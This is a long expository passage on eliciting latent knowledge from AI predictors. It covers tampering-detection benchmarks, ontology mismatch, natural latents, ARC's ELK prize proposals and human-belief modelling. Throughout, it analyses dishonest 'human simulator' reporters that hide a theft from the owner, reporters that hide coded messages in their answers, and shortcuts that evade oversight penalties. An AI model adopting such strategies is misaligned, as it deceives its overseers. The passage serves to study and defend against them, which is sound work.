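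This approach also depends on attackers failing visibly, and some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail. It can't easily distinguish a system that tampers from one that protects the measurements against someone else's tampering, because evidence of tampering could appear in both cases.

The other structural difference is the reason the measurements agree. On an ordinary night, the shine, hardness and printed contents all indicate a diamond because there is one, whereas after successful tampering they agree because somebody arranged it. A predictor might represent this difference internally even though its forecasts look the same in both cases. Exclusion fine-tuning was meant to exploit this, but a version that omitted half of the procedure scored 0.90 on the diamond data, so the researchers doubt their explanation of why the method works.

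In their forum post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Roger and colleagues guess that tampering is the most important and tractable class of ELK problems. A commenter objected that people can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do. Roger and colleagues partly agree. They think measurements could work for a power plant, where the owner can check whether it generates electricity, but perhaps not for research whose quality people can judge only once it is finished.

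In later work, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* relates tampering detection to training strong models on labels from weaker ones, and argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than solving the general problem. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) presents a method that trains several hypotheses to fit the same data while encouraging them to disagree confidently on some other examples, and reports strong performance on measurement tampering detection.

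In the three-feature vault, such a method might find both d and v − c. The owner still wouldn't know which was correct, but could reject any plan for which the two gave different values, including a hidden theft. This would protect the diamond if at least one hypothesis in the set was right about the theft, though it would also reject some safe plans.

### Every scored state could have been an anchor

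The benchmark is a better test for the owner's purposes than matching words or classifying reviews, because it includes states in which the evidence is misleading. But Roger and colleagues could calculate a score only because they had the true answers. For the vault, they could run the program and check the list. For the stories, they asked the language model GPT-4 whether the AI would reach its target, so those answers were another model's judgements.

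Each scored example therefore has an internal state and a label that the researchers accept as correct. They used these pairs as anchors when they trained a probe on the true answers for comparison. Withholding the labels from a detector simulates an owner who doesn't know the truth, but the states can still be anchored because the labels exist. Any future benchmark will have the same limit, since scoring needs trusted answers.

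A high score is still evidence about unanchorable states if they resemble the states in the test. The results on the stories give some reason for caution. Probing for evidence and dirtiness probing solved an easier version as far as the researchers could measure, but both fell well short on the harder one. The easier version had a broader trusted set, and the AI's honest plans rarely sounded like tampering. An attack based on physics that nobody understands could differ from the trusted examples much more than the hard stories did, and no score can measure how much worse the detectors would do.

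## Concepts that only the machine represents

Even an honest, well-informed labeller could have a model of the world with no variable for "diamond". An *ontology* is the set of things and properties into which a model divides the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the machine's variables do not correspond simply to the human's. The machine's model may then contain nothing that determines whether the diamond is in the room, or it may contain something important that the vault's owner has no words to ask about.

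### How the two models can differ

The usual example is a machine that models physics at a finer level than people do. People might think about rigid bodies and fluids while the machine's model contains only atoms, or use the standard model of particle physics while the machine's model describes vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful for building simplified examples but don't expect them to be common. They also expect these mismatches to be among the easier ones to repair, because scientists are good at working out how new structures give rise to old ones.

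A machine could also use higher-level abstractions than we do. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that makes long-term predictions from principles about memes and sociology, without referring to what individual people believe or want. Such a system should still predict well what individuals will say. The mismatch is dangerous because a human simulator needs only those predictions, while an honest reporter has to reconstruct facts about individuals from unfamiliar principles.

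According to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021), the most worrying mismatches are those with no clean description, where the machine's variables are neither finer nor coarser than ours. The machine might mix its rules for how to think with its beliefs about objects, or it might reason from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. The report states that people could recognise some of the structures inside large language models, but that there were many others they could not. It also describes it as plausible that these models mostly use human concepts.

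Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic in *Natural Latents* (2025). They point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must already have picked out most of the things a word could mean. They also cite research that found apparent human concepts inside neural networks, and research suggesting that different networks converge on similar internal representations. They conclude that convergence is largely the default. But a search for recognisable features can't show how much of a network consists of unrecognisable ones.

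### Two directions of translation

Suppose the machine tracks the velocity of every molecule in a room, and the human has only a thermometer. Anyone with the velocities can calculate the temperature, but nobody can recover the velocities from the temperature. If z is the machine's state and h is the human's description, there is a function g with h = g(z), but no function k with z = k(h).

Whether human concepts can be computed from the machine's model is therefore a separate question from whether the machine's concepts can be expressed in human terms. The function g may be very long, since a model made of atoms needs a rule for which arrangements count as a diamond, but it can exist even when most of z means nothing to us.

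Chess provides some evidence that such functions exist. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can still be estimated accurately from the trained network's internal state. This is encouraging because nothing in the training rewarded human-like play. However, both players see the whole board, so the result doesn't show that a fact hidden from one observer would be as easy to recover.

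Computing human concepts from the machine's model may be enough for safety. An owner who learns that a plan ends with the diamond gone can reject the plan without understanding how it works.

### The case for asking only plain questions

Christiano and colleagues call this more modest aim *narrow elicitation*. It covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer for someone who understood what was happening. The machine doesn't have to explain new concepts. It may even attribute an event beyond human understanding to chance, as long as it gets the plain facts right.

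Their examples show how many cases the word "plain" can cover. Suppose the machine's model contains only constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The answer should be yes, even though the model contains no permanent chair. If someone has swapped the chair for an identical one, answering that nothing happened to it would be plainly wrong. People care about why the chair looks the same, and they understand the explanation "it is an ordinary chair that nobody touched."

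Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain cause him to say "7". People expect no explanation for his choice beyond randomness, so "chance" is an acceptable answer to why he said it. If Alice instead asks for the capital of France and the machines cause him to say "Paris", people would say he answered that way because he learned it at school, and they would be wrong.

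The same reasoning helps with a partly mistaken concept, such as miasma. If ten guests fall ill after a party and people use "miasma" for whatever causes such clusters, Christiano and colleagues would like the machine to answer that miasma was present, even though its own model contains viruses. If someone poisoned the guests one by one, the machine should answer that miasma was absent, because the poisoner only imitated the usual pattern. They treat this as a philosophical border case and wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of a training method.

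"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that there is a good chance narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people alive, healthy and free to learn, people can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. In the report's example of how this might work, a person judges only the next 24 hours and picks the version of tomorrow's self they would most trust to decide. That self makes the same choice about the following day, and so on, so nobody has to evaluate the distant future using today's concepts.

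This assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe while an AI system carries out complex plans, and that it is acceptable for AI systems to wait while people work out what they want. Even a short delay could be a serious disadvantage if competitors don't wait.

### Harms that no existing question picks out

People can sometimes learn about a harm without having a concept for its cause. Suppose a new lock gives off an unknown kind of radiation that will make the guards ill in ten years. The owner has no word for the radiation but can ask whether the guards will be healthy in ten years. A truthful "no" is enough to reject the lock. This works only if the owner thinks to ask about the guards and the machine can predict that far ahead.

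The plan is less convincing when the harm changes the people who judge it. Christiano and colleagues describe someone who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Every day in between, the viewer is fed, healthy and apparently thinking normally, so plain questions about any of those days would get reassuring answers.

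Narrow elicitation can't answer the question "Did someone manipulate me?" According to Christiano and colleagues, their version of narrow elicitation can't distinguish random influences from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

One proposal is to compare possible worlds. Suppose the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and had no prior reason to prefer one. If 999 of the resulting future selves think the paperclip plan is bad, the owner can discount the one who likes it, without knowing how the advertisement worked. This works only if manipulation is rare among the alternatives. If the marketer had designed 600 of the 1,000 advertisements, the owner would be wrong to trust the majority.

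Christiano and colleagues note that the comparison could also fail if most unfamiliar mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, because the average over possible atmospheres would then favour the conclusions of mad people. They would therefore add a presumption in favour of the conditions humans are adapted to. The comparison also requires the machine to answer questions about what an adversary might have done instead, which may be harder than reporting what it expects to happen. They describe the approach as their current best guess.

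The case for narrow elicitation is therefore strong in the SmartVault, where the owner knows what it means to lose a diamond. It is weaker for a system that influences people's values over many years, because correctly translating every concept people already have could still leave the harm unreported.

### When a concept must carry over

The miasma example suggests that two models might have to share whatever explains a pattern that both predict. Wentworth and Lorell formalize this idea with two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same pair of observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses a latent variable, Λᴬ or Λᴮ, to explain how the observables are related. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever the internal structure of his model.

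Their theorem uses these conditions:

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: once the latent variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ). This holds for both agents' latents.
- *Redundancy*: each observable alone determines Alice's latent, so Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Measurements of either half of the container reveal it, and once it is known, the detailed state of one half gives almost no further information about the other.

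If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. Alice's latent can be read from either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of the information they share. In Bob's model, only Λᴮ connects X₁ and X₂, so Λᴮ must contain everything they share, including Alice's latent.

Redundancy is also necessary if the guarantee must hold for whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

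The result also holds approximately. Let ε_med measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing just one observable. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent once Bob's is known. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same again. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. Seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, so the coin's bias must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits.

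The inequality doesn't require Alice's latent to satisfy mediation. Suppose Alice is the vault's owner, Bob is the machine, and X₁ and X₂ are the views from two cameras. Alice's latent can be "the diamond is here", even though this doesn't explain everything the views have in common, such as the lighting. If every theft is visible, each view shows whether the diamond is there. Any machine model that makes the same predictions and fully explains how the views are related must then contain this information, even if it describes the vault only in terms of atoms.

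Wentworth and Lorell show that a translation exists but not how to find it. They acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Why a hidden theft falls outside the theorem

Now suppose that undetectable thefts sometimes occur, and that both cameras show a diamond throughout these thefts. Both views can be used to determine only whether the video *shows* a diamond, not whether the diamond is still there. The theorem therefore guarantees that the machine's model contains what the human simulator needs, but does not guarantee that it contains what the direct translator needs.

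The approximate version doesn't help. Suppose a hidden theft occurs on one night in 1,000, and there are no other thefts. The uncertainty about whether the diamond is gone is then about 0.0114 bits, because the answer is nearly always "no". The cameras don't reduce this uncertainty, so ε_red is also 0.0114. Even with no mediation error, the theorem's bound on the remaining uncertainty is 0.0228 bits, twice the original uncertainty, so a machine whose latent contains nothing about the theft would satisfy it.

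Choosing different observables doesn't help the owner. A theft makes the pedestal lighter and the thief's bag heavier, so either weight would reveal it, but the owner and the machine disagree about these weights when a plan fools the owner. The machine predicts a light pedestal and the owner predicts a heavy one. If they agreed, the owner would already know about the theft.

They might still agree about the weights on ordinary nights and during familiar thefts, but the theorem would then guarantee a translation only for states that occur in that mixture.

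Suppose the machine has a latent that can be read from either of two observables. If the human model explained everything connecting those observables, the human's latents would determine the machine's. The machine's latent can therefore be a machine-only concept only if the human model leaves some of that connection unexplained. Miasma theory, for example, left many facts about infection unexplained.

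### How much information a translation loses

Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, proposes a measure of what disappears in translation. Let T be the sender's internal representation, T̃ the version the receiver can use, and Y the fact of interest to the sender. The mutual information I(T; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about Y. Takahashi defines the *transformation loss* as

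ΔI = I(T; Y) − I(T̃; Y).

Suppose four cases are equally likely: the diamond is on the left shelf, it is on the right shelf, a thief took it through the door, or a thief took it through the roof. The machine's state identifies the case, so it carries two bits of information. A reporter that answers only "here" or "gone" keeps one bit and drops the other. If the owner only wants to know whether the diamond is there, the target is the bit the reporter keeps, so the loss is zero.

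A large loss of information can therefore be harmless. A reporter that doesn't mention which of eight equally likely shelves holds the diamond loses three bits. In the example where a hidden theft happens on one night in 1,000, a human simulator that misses every theft loses only 0.0114 bits, although that was all the information that mattered. An owner would have to weight the lost information by the harm it could prevent.

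Zero loss doesn't guarantee a correct translation either. A reporter that always outputs "gone" when the diamond is here and "here" when it is gone gets every answer wrong, yet it loses no information, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. To detect the reversal, or to measure the loss at all, the owner needs to know how the machine's states relate to the truth, which for hidden thefts requires the missing anchors.

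Takahashi presents the formula as a first approximation and leaves the technical theory to later work. He is mainly interested in how people with different world models understand each other. He suggests that AI systems acting as go-betweens should show what each translation leaves out, for example by listing the topics missing from a summary. In the vault example, the list could remind the owner to ask about the roof. Such a list would be less useful for a distinction that has no human name.

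### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

People might learn the missing concept. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) aimed to find knowledge that AlphaZero had and humans lacked, then test whether people could use it. The participants were four top chess grandmasters, including former and current world champions.

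Schut and colleagues first looked for parts of AlphaZero's network where its own games might produce something that human games don't. Using 17,184 positions, they compared how many independent directions the network's internal states covered in each set of games. AlphaZero's games covered more at the end of the network's main section and in the part that chooses moves, but not in the raw input, so a greater variety of positions probably doesn't explain the difference. They treat the number of directions only as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

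They represented a concept as a vector v in the network's internal space. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so they compared the line of play it preferred with a worse line from the same search. They then looked for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at each step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the internal states along the better and worse lines. The concept should be more present when AlphaZero plays well. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. (A vector of zeros satisfies either version, so a working search also needs a rule to exclude it.)

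Many such vectors would be useless to a human player. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and examples of it helped another AI system learn to play similar positions. They then selected positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

In one chess position, most players would continue attacking the black king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues found such ideas hard to name without oversimplifying, so they used examples to teach them.

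The grandmasters tried some positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more. Afterwards they were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that all four improved. This is good evidence that people can learn some machine concepts without first having a word for them.

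The 2023 version goes further, describing AlphaZero's additional knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment doesn't support a claim that general, because the researchers had already removed concepts that they couldn't teach to another AI system. The sample was also small, at four exceptional players, and comparing their results before and after teaching can't easily distinguish learning a new concept from becoming more familiar with the type of puzzle.

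A chess player who doubts AlphaZero's move can also check it easily by playing on and seeing who wins. An owner learning a concept of hidden tampering from the machine's examples would have no such check if both the examples and their labels came from a system that might be wrong. Teaching could still help if it enabled the owner to stage the attack, which would provide the missing shared observation.

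### New words for machine concepts

Some researchers propose inventing words for such concepts. Hewitt and colleagues argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that when human and machine concepts differ, people can't refer to a new concept concisely and don't yet understand it. A new word solves only the first problem, but Hewitt and colleagues think it helps understanding most when the concept is just beyond what people already know, as AlphaZero's ideas may have been for the grandmasters.

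*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes an experiment by Hewitt and colleagues which shows that a word can refer to a model's concept even when people don't understand why. They trained a new word to make a language model answer in a single sentence, then asked the model what the word meant. The model offered "lack" as a synonym. This makes little sense to an English speaker, but when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the model's responses became substantially shorter.

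The synonym worked on the model, so it reflected something about how the model processes language, but a person who relied on the ordinary meaning of "lack" would have misunderstood it. The researchers could recognise the mismatch because anyone can see whether an answer is short. If a model used a familiar word for a kind of tampering that nobody could observe, the owner might assume the ordinary meaning and never discover the mismatch.

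A new word might still be useful to an owner who doesn't understand it. If it reliably picked out dangerous plans, the owner could reject every plan it applied to. But to train the word or check its reliability, someone would have to identify some dangerous plans correctly, which again requires anchors or a reason to trust the machine's own classification.

### Is there always a correct translation?

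The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that, for human languages, there may be no single correct map to find. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". If the linguist adjusts the translations of other words to match, each choice could fit everything the speaker says and does. Quine concluded that no further fact makes one of these translations right and the others wrong.

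Wentworth and Lorell begin from a related problem in Quine's work, which is that two theories can make the same predictions while having completely different internal structures. The evidence then leaves open which theory is true, though one of them might still be. Quine's indeterminacy of translation is a stronger claim, under which even someone who knew all the relevant facts couldn't pick out a single correct translation.

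His examples are mostly harmless for narrow elicitation. A diamond is on the pedestal exactly when an undetached part of a diamond is there, so both translations give the same answer to the owner's question, and the owner doesn't need to choose between them.

The concepts "diamond" and "something that looks like a diamond to the owner" agree on every correctly labelled anchor, but during a hidden theft only the second applies. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal is a fact about the vault and does not depend on how anyone translates the machine's state. Quine's argument gives some reason to doubt, however, that there is always a fact about whether that state represents the diamond or only its appearance.

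The philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason to pursue the question anyway. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards propositions, such as that it is hot outside. He sets the challenge of "thought logging", or recording a system's relevant attitudes over time. With a complete log, the owner could learn whether the machine believed that the diamond was gone. But to build one, researchers would need a way to decide which beliefs to attribute to the machine, so they would face Quine's problem again.

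Evidence beyond the anchors can sometimes decide between interpretations. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond and that a scale under the pedestal will register no weight. If the same internal feature drives the forecast for the scale, that feature more plausibly represents the diamond's absence than something about the picture. The linguist can't separate a rabbit from its parts in this way, because the two always occur together.

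In other cases, the predictor may not represent the relevant fact at all. If it has learned only that videos from this vault end with a diamond, a confident answer about a hidden theft would come from the reporter rather than from anything the predictor represents.

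## Assumptions that could fix the map where there are no anchors

When several maps fit every anchor, choosing between them requires a further assumption. This could be a preference built into training, a claim about how the owner forms beliefs, or a claim that the human's model and the machine's have the same shape. Anchors can provide evidence against such an assumption, for example if the owner stages a theft and the chosen reporter gets it wrong, but they can't confirm it for a state that nobody can label.

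Christiano and colleagues look for a way to make training select an honest reporter. They assume that every label is correct and add a penalty to the reporter's loss, as in the earlier calculation, so that training selects the reporter with the lower penalty. They try five penalties, and for each they describe a possible predictor for which a dishonest reporter would have the lower penalty.

### A simple reporter or a quick one

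A penalty on complexity relies on the assumption that translating is simpler than imitating a person. The human simulator has to contain the whole human model, including every concept and the relations between them. The direct translator needs only a rule for recognising each concept in the predictor's state. If the owner trains a reporter for one question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, the translator needs rules for a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the whole model.

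This fails if the predictor's model is much more detailed than the human's. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human model, but the direct translator may have to work up from force fields to atoms, then to molecules and solid objects, and each added layer can make its rules longer.

Christiano and colleagues work through a precise example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. To locate such an object, the direct translator must store its exact pattern of cells.

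The stored pattern grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. Suppose the translator needs n bits to store a pattern of n cells, and the simulator needs 1,000 + 10√n bits for the human model. The translator is then smaller at 100 cells (100 bits against 1,100), but the simulator is smaller at 10,000 cells (2,000 bits against 10,000).

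A penalty on computing time assumes instead that looking up an answer takes less work than reasoning like a person. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and the direct translator can reuse that result, while the human simulator has to start from the video. But just reading a predictor with 10¹³ variables may be slow, whereas human reasoning about an easy training episode takes a fixed amount of time.

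Questions that are hard to answer from the video by human reasoning would slow the human simulator down, but they help only if the predictor has already answered them internally. Neither reporter could read an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that someone will find a suitable data set, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the one about complexity.

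An owner can measure the size and speed of any reporter that training produces. But the owner could learn whether a penalty favours honesty only by comparing those measurements with a direct translator's, and nobody has a direct translator.

### The robber who steals only if nobody will know

The predictor computes the video last. The direct translator can read variables computed earlier, such as the diamond's position, while the human simulator needs the finished video. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the reporter for all the computation that went into the values it reads. The penalty would also cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work.

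Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed the rip, because a person's answer depends on the rip.

Now suppose a more careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it shows a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Say the predictor computes the tampering at step 10, the theft at step 50 and the end of the video at step 100. The direct translator stops at step 50 and an ordinary human simulator at step 100. But a third reporter could stop as soon as it has established that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* the human will believe that it is. At step 10 it is still unsettled whether the robber will steal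 the diamond, but the human is already certain to believe it is safe, so this reporter stops there and answers "safe".

In training episodes with correct labels, the human's belief is true, so a reporter that takes the shortcut of reporting that belief never makes an error. The shortcut also saves computation whenever the belief can be predicted before the fact can. The penalty then favours this reporter over the direct translator, although this reporter is sure to miss the careful robber's theft.

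If the owner could stage such a robbery and label it correctly, training on that label would penalize this shortcut. But training could still produce a similar shortcut based on what the better-informed labeller will believe.

### Too many predictors and strange coincidences

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find the diamond, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, but the same check would give meaningless answers with a different predictor. The human simulator reads only the variables for the video, so it works with any predictor that stores video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with.

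A reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising its own predictor, then imitating a human when paired with that predictor and answering nonsense when paired with any other. Memorising a complicated predictor would take a lot of space, so the complexity penalty would discourage it. But a predictor that applies a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms has a short description, so memorising it takes little space, even if the rule for recognising a diamond among the atoms is long.

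The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many situations, including unlabeled ones. Suppose a robber takes the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault succeeds 1% of the time, and another 1% of the time it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. Let X be a property of the vault's actions that looks harmless but helps corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly reading one memory address. When X occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering, while a person who notices X still assigns it a 1% chance.

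| When X occurs | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "tampering" | 49% | 25% |
| Answers "diamond safe" | 1% | 25% |
| Gives both answers | 0.5% | under 1% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | about 6% |

When X occurs, the picture looks safe about half the time. A person would explain each safe-looking picture by either tampering or a successful defence, consider the two equally likely, and see no need to assume both. The human simulator copies this reasoning, so its answers make tampering and safety almost mutually exclusive, although nothing in the vault makes them so. In 1,000 cases where X occurs, an owner counting the simulator's answers would find about 250 cases of tampering, about 250 of safety, and fewer than ten of both. If the two were independent, about 60 cases would have both.

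Unlike the other penalties, this one is a count the owner can make without knowing the truth about any case. It therefore uses exactly the states that anchors leave out.

But a reporter could adjust its answers to remove the coincidences. To do so, it would have to determine which way the human model is wrong, and the obvious method is to run the huge predictor many times, which would be slower than translating. Christiano and colleagues reply that a medium-sized model might be enough. Suppose the human model has size N, the medium one 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. If the compute for a run is proportional to model size, a million runs of the medium model take about two millionths of the compute of one run of the predictor.

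They expect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth, whereas people choosing between several consistent stories usually also favor simpler ones. They call this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage. Checking consistency seems the most promising of the five ideas, partly because the cheating reporter has to do much more than imitate a person.

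A penalty that fails to rule out a dishonest reporter might still be useful if it forces that reporter to contain an honest one. The reporter that misses the careful robber must still translate correctly in cases where the human's belief doesn't help. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people, with AI assistance, could learn the translator and its shortcuts separately and then use only the translator. They think the chance of making the penalties good enough for this is below 50%.

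Another suggestion is to shorten the translator by not storing it in full. If the predictor represents the world in terms of quarks, the owner could describe a diamond as something rare, hard and sparkly that occurs in the Earth's mantle, then search for any pattern of quarks that fits these facts. A few facts might pick out diamonds uniquely, and the rest of what people know about diamonds would then provide a check. But the description also has to exclude the human simulator, since "what a person would call a diamond" fits the same facts.

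### What 197 proposals added

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, for a total of $274,000 including 24 honourable mentions. A proposal could win by handling the counterexamples already listed. The Center then described a further counterexample for each family of winning proposals, so none of them solves the problem in the worst case.

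One family of proposals began with two worlds that produce the same video, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, while the direct translator gives different ones. The idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state.

Proposals of this kind can fail because a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that starts a random choice. Suppose a viewer of the video would think theft 10% likely. The reporter scrambles the state into a number between 0 and 1 and answers "stolen" whenever the number is below 0.1. Its answers now differ between worlds with the same video, but they have nothing to do with whether the diamond is missing. Scrambling numbers is easy, so this reporter is nearly as simple and fast as the human simulator. The Center gave honourable mentions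 to the best of these proposals.

The most common winning idea was to require answers that are useful to a second AI system, which would try to reconstruct the predictor's state from them. The reporter would get a higher reward when the reconstruction was good. Random answers would help little with this, but a reporter could hide information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that the human can't check. Requiring short, consistent answers would block the simplest ways of doing this. The reporter could still hide information in answers about facts that the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Whether someone has tampered with the camera is also such a fact, so the reporter might use its answer about tampering to carry a code.

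Another winner proposed requiring continuity, which is close to the smoothness bound on anchors. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The diamond disappears every time. The direct translator's answers barely change from the ninth attempt to the tenth, but the human simulator's switch from "gone" to "here". A penalty on sudden switches would catch the simulator if the predictor stored similar worlds as similar numbers. But if the predictor stores the world as a list of sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the list while greatly changing the world it describes, so the direct translator would switch more often than the simulator.

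Three further families won prizes.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Let the reporter read only a few of the predictor's values | The facts may need fewer values than the whole video | The careful robber: fewer values may settle what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state, keeping answers but not the video | The reporter can't tell what a human would see | The most compact code may be a summary of human beliefs |
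| Change the state until one answer changes, rerun the predictor, and check the other answers | A change to a real cause has believable effects | The reporter watches for a change and treats it as an instruction to invent a matching story |

A last proposal used a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the one before. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. If each new reporter is a small revision of the previous one, the reporters might then stay honest as the predictors become more powerful. The Center compares this with a view common among machine-learning researchers, that a system which learns to be honest early will stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a bigger change.

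The counterexample is a predictor that adds a second prediction method and averages the two forecasts. In the Game of Life, it might first track objects and later also track cells. The second method may carry only 1% of the weight at first, but the reporter needs a complete new dictionary to translate it. Adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler than learning one. The reporter would then be honest only about facts the predictor stores using the old method. Tests on anchors might miss this as long as the old method handles the anchored cases.

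All these counterexamples are worst cases, and most of them assume that imitating a human is much simpler or faster than translating. The contest didn't test how often such cases occur in real networks.

### When human beliefs cover every feature

The most definite positive result uses a model of the labeller. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré ask when one can infer a labeller's values from ratings based on mistaken beliefs. As in Lang's earlier work on partial observation, the unknown is the person's values, not the machine's knowledge, but the answer also depends on translating between two sets of concepts.

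They describe each situation ξ by a list, λ(ξ), of how strongly each relevant feature is actually present. A person who sees an observation o believes the strengths are ε(o), which may differ from λ(ξ). The list R contains the value the person places on each feature. The situation's true value is λ(ξ)·R, the sum of each strength times its value, but the person rates the observation as ε(o)·R.

Suppose λ and ε are known and R is not. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the true value of every situation if each λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the believed lists ε(o). The same weights that combine the lists then combine the ratings:

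if λ(ξ) = Σ wₒ ε(o), then true value of ξ = Σ wₒ × (rating of o).

The *coverage condition* requires that the person's beliefs about the observations they do see cover every direction in which real situations can differ. The person doesn't have to judge every situation correctly, or even see every situation.

In their first example, a child rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

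| Story | Feature strengths | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 show that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 and a moral lesson is worth −1. It then follows from story 1 that rule-breaking is worth −2, and from story 3 that scariness is worth 1. These four ratings are enough to predict the child's opinion of any story with these features.

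The condition fails when a dimension is missing. Suppose an engineer rates blocks of code, each described by a list of features, and the first feature is a security hole. One block has a hole, but the engineer doesn't notice it and believes the block's list is (0, 0, 0, 1), which means valid code and nothing else. If the engineer also believes that no other block has a hole, every believed list begins with 0. The ratings then fit equally well whether a hole is worth −10 or +10, so a system trained on them might add holes on purpose.

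This can be fixed if the engineer correctly recognises just one hole. Suppose valid code is worth 5 and a hole is worth −10. The engineer rates the misjudged block 5 and another block, whose hole is obvious, −5. The difference shows that a hole lowers a block's value by 10, so the misjudged block is really worth −5. The engineer never has to find out about the hole in the misjudged block, and the false rating is useful because the system knows what the engineer believed.

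The three-feature vault doesn't meet this condition. If it did, one visible theft would show the owner how bad a hidden one is. The owner believes the state is (1, 1, 0) on an ordinary night, (0, 0, 0) when the video shows an empty pedestal and (0, 1, 1) during visible tampering. The true state in a hidden theft is (0, 1, 0), which is not a weighted sum of those three lists. Adding the owner's belief during a hidden theft doesn't help, because it is also (1, 1, 0).

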